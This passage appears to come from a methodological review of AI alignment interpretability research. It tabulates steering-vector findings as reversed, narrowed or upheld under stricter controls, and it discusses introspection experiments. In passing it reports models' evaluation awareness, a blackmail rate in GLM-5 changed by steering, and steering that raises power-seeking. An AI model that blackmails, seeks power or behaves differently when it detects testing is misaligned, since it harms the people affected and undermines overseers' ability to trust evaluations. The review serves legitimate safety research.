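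The evaluator vector raised power-seeking by 23 points while the criterion vector lowered it by 6, a difference the Gaussian control could not have shown. The original claim about automated grading is therefore too broad, at least for power-seeking. The original vector left Machiavellianism unchanged in this replication, perhaps because its components pushed in opposite directions. The reader described the work as rushed, so these figures are best treated as preliminary.

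Rival explanations have also weakened claims that models can introspect. In concept injection, a researcher adds a concept's vector to a model's hidden states and asks the model whether it notices anything unusual. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) repeated such experiments on many models and tested explanations that do not involve introspection. Those explanations accounted for much of the apparent ability, although Shiller could not test the most capable commercial models in the same way.

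### Sorting the outcomes

In the table below, "reversed" means that the named object did no better than its controls. "Narrowed" means that an effect remained but supported a weaker claim. "Upheld" means only that the finding held under the comparison listed, and "untested" means that no one has yet made the closer comparison.

| Finding | First comparison | Closer comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
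| A harm direction changes Llama's refusals | Replies without steering | Random directions of equal norm | Reversed |
| An evaluation vector changes GLM-5's blackmail rate | Model without steering | Vectors from unrelated sentences | Narrowed |
| Suppressing evaluation awareness reduces refusal | Random neurons in the same layers | The same intervention with the refusal component preserved | Narrowed |
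| A direction detects evaluation prompts | New questions in familiar framings | Unfamiliar framings in matched formats | Narrowed |
| Four domains share a persona subspace | Random subspaces | Style subspaces | Narrowed |
| A vector for automated grading raises power-seeking | Model without steering | A random vector and the vector's own components | Narrowed |
| Chosen neurons control mentions of being tested | No intervention | Random neurons in the same layers | Upheld |
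| A moral subspace has a causal effect | No intervention | Random subspaces | Upheld |
| Removing the persona subspace prevents misalignment | One random subspace | A subspace the network uses as heavily | Untested |
| Abstention directions are specific to abstention | Isotropic directions | Covariance-matched directions or vectors from unrelated questions | Untested |

The anti-sycophancy vector in *SteerCheck* also belongs among the narrowed findings, since it beat isotropic directions but narrowly missed the threshold against sign-randomised ones.

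The two upheld findings were tested only against random neurons or subspaces. A stricter control might narrow them, just as preserving the refusal component narrowed the claim about evaluation awareness and refusal. The reversed finding, by contrast, failed a comparison that is usually easy to pass.

The table cannot be used to estimate how often alignment findings fail. Researchers are more likely to rerun a comparison when they suspect a problem, and surprising failures attract more attention than routine successes. Several rows also come from the same research programme or model, so they are not independent.

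Studies that test many vectors come closer to giving a rate. *SteerCheck* cites work showing that steering vectors can fail when prompts change, that their reliability varies by model and method, and that changing only the source of the activations can change whether steering succeeds. These findings concern whether a vector works reliably, not whether its effect is specific. Raj's experiments address specificity more directly. Across only four models, the real vectors stood out from random directions almost every time, but from label-shuffled ones in fewer than three-quarters of cases.

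The cases here show that a loose comparison can inflate an alignment finding, but not how often this happens. To estimate a failure rate for the field, researchers would have to sample published findings without regard to their results and rerun each one against controls fixed in advance. They would also need positive controls to distinguish false findings from weak tests.
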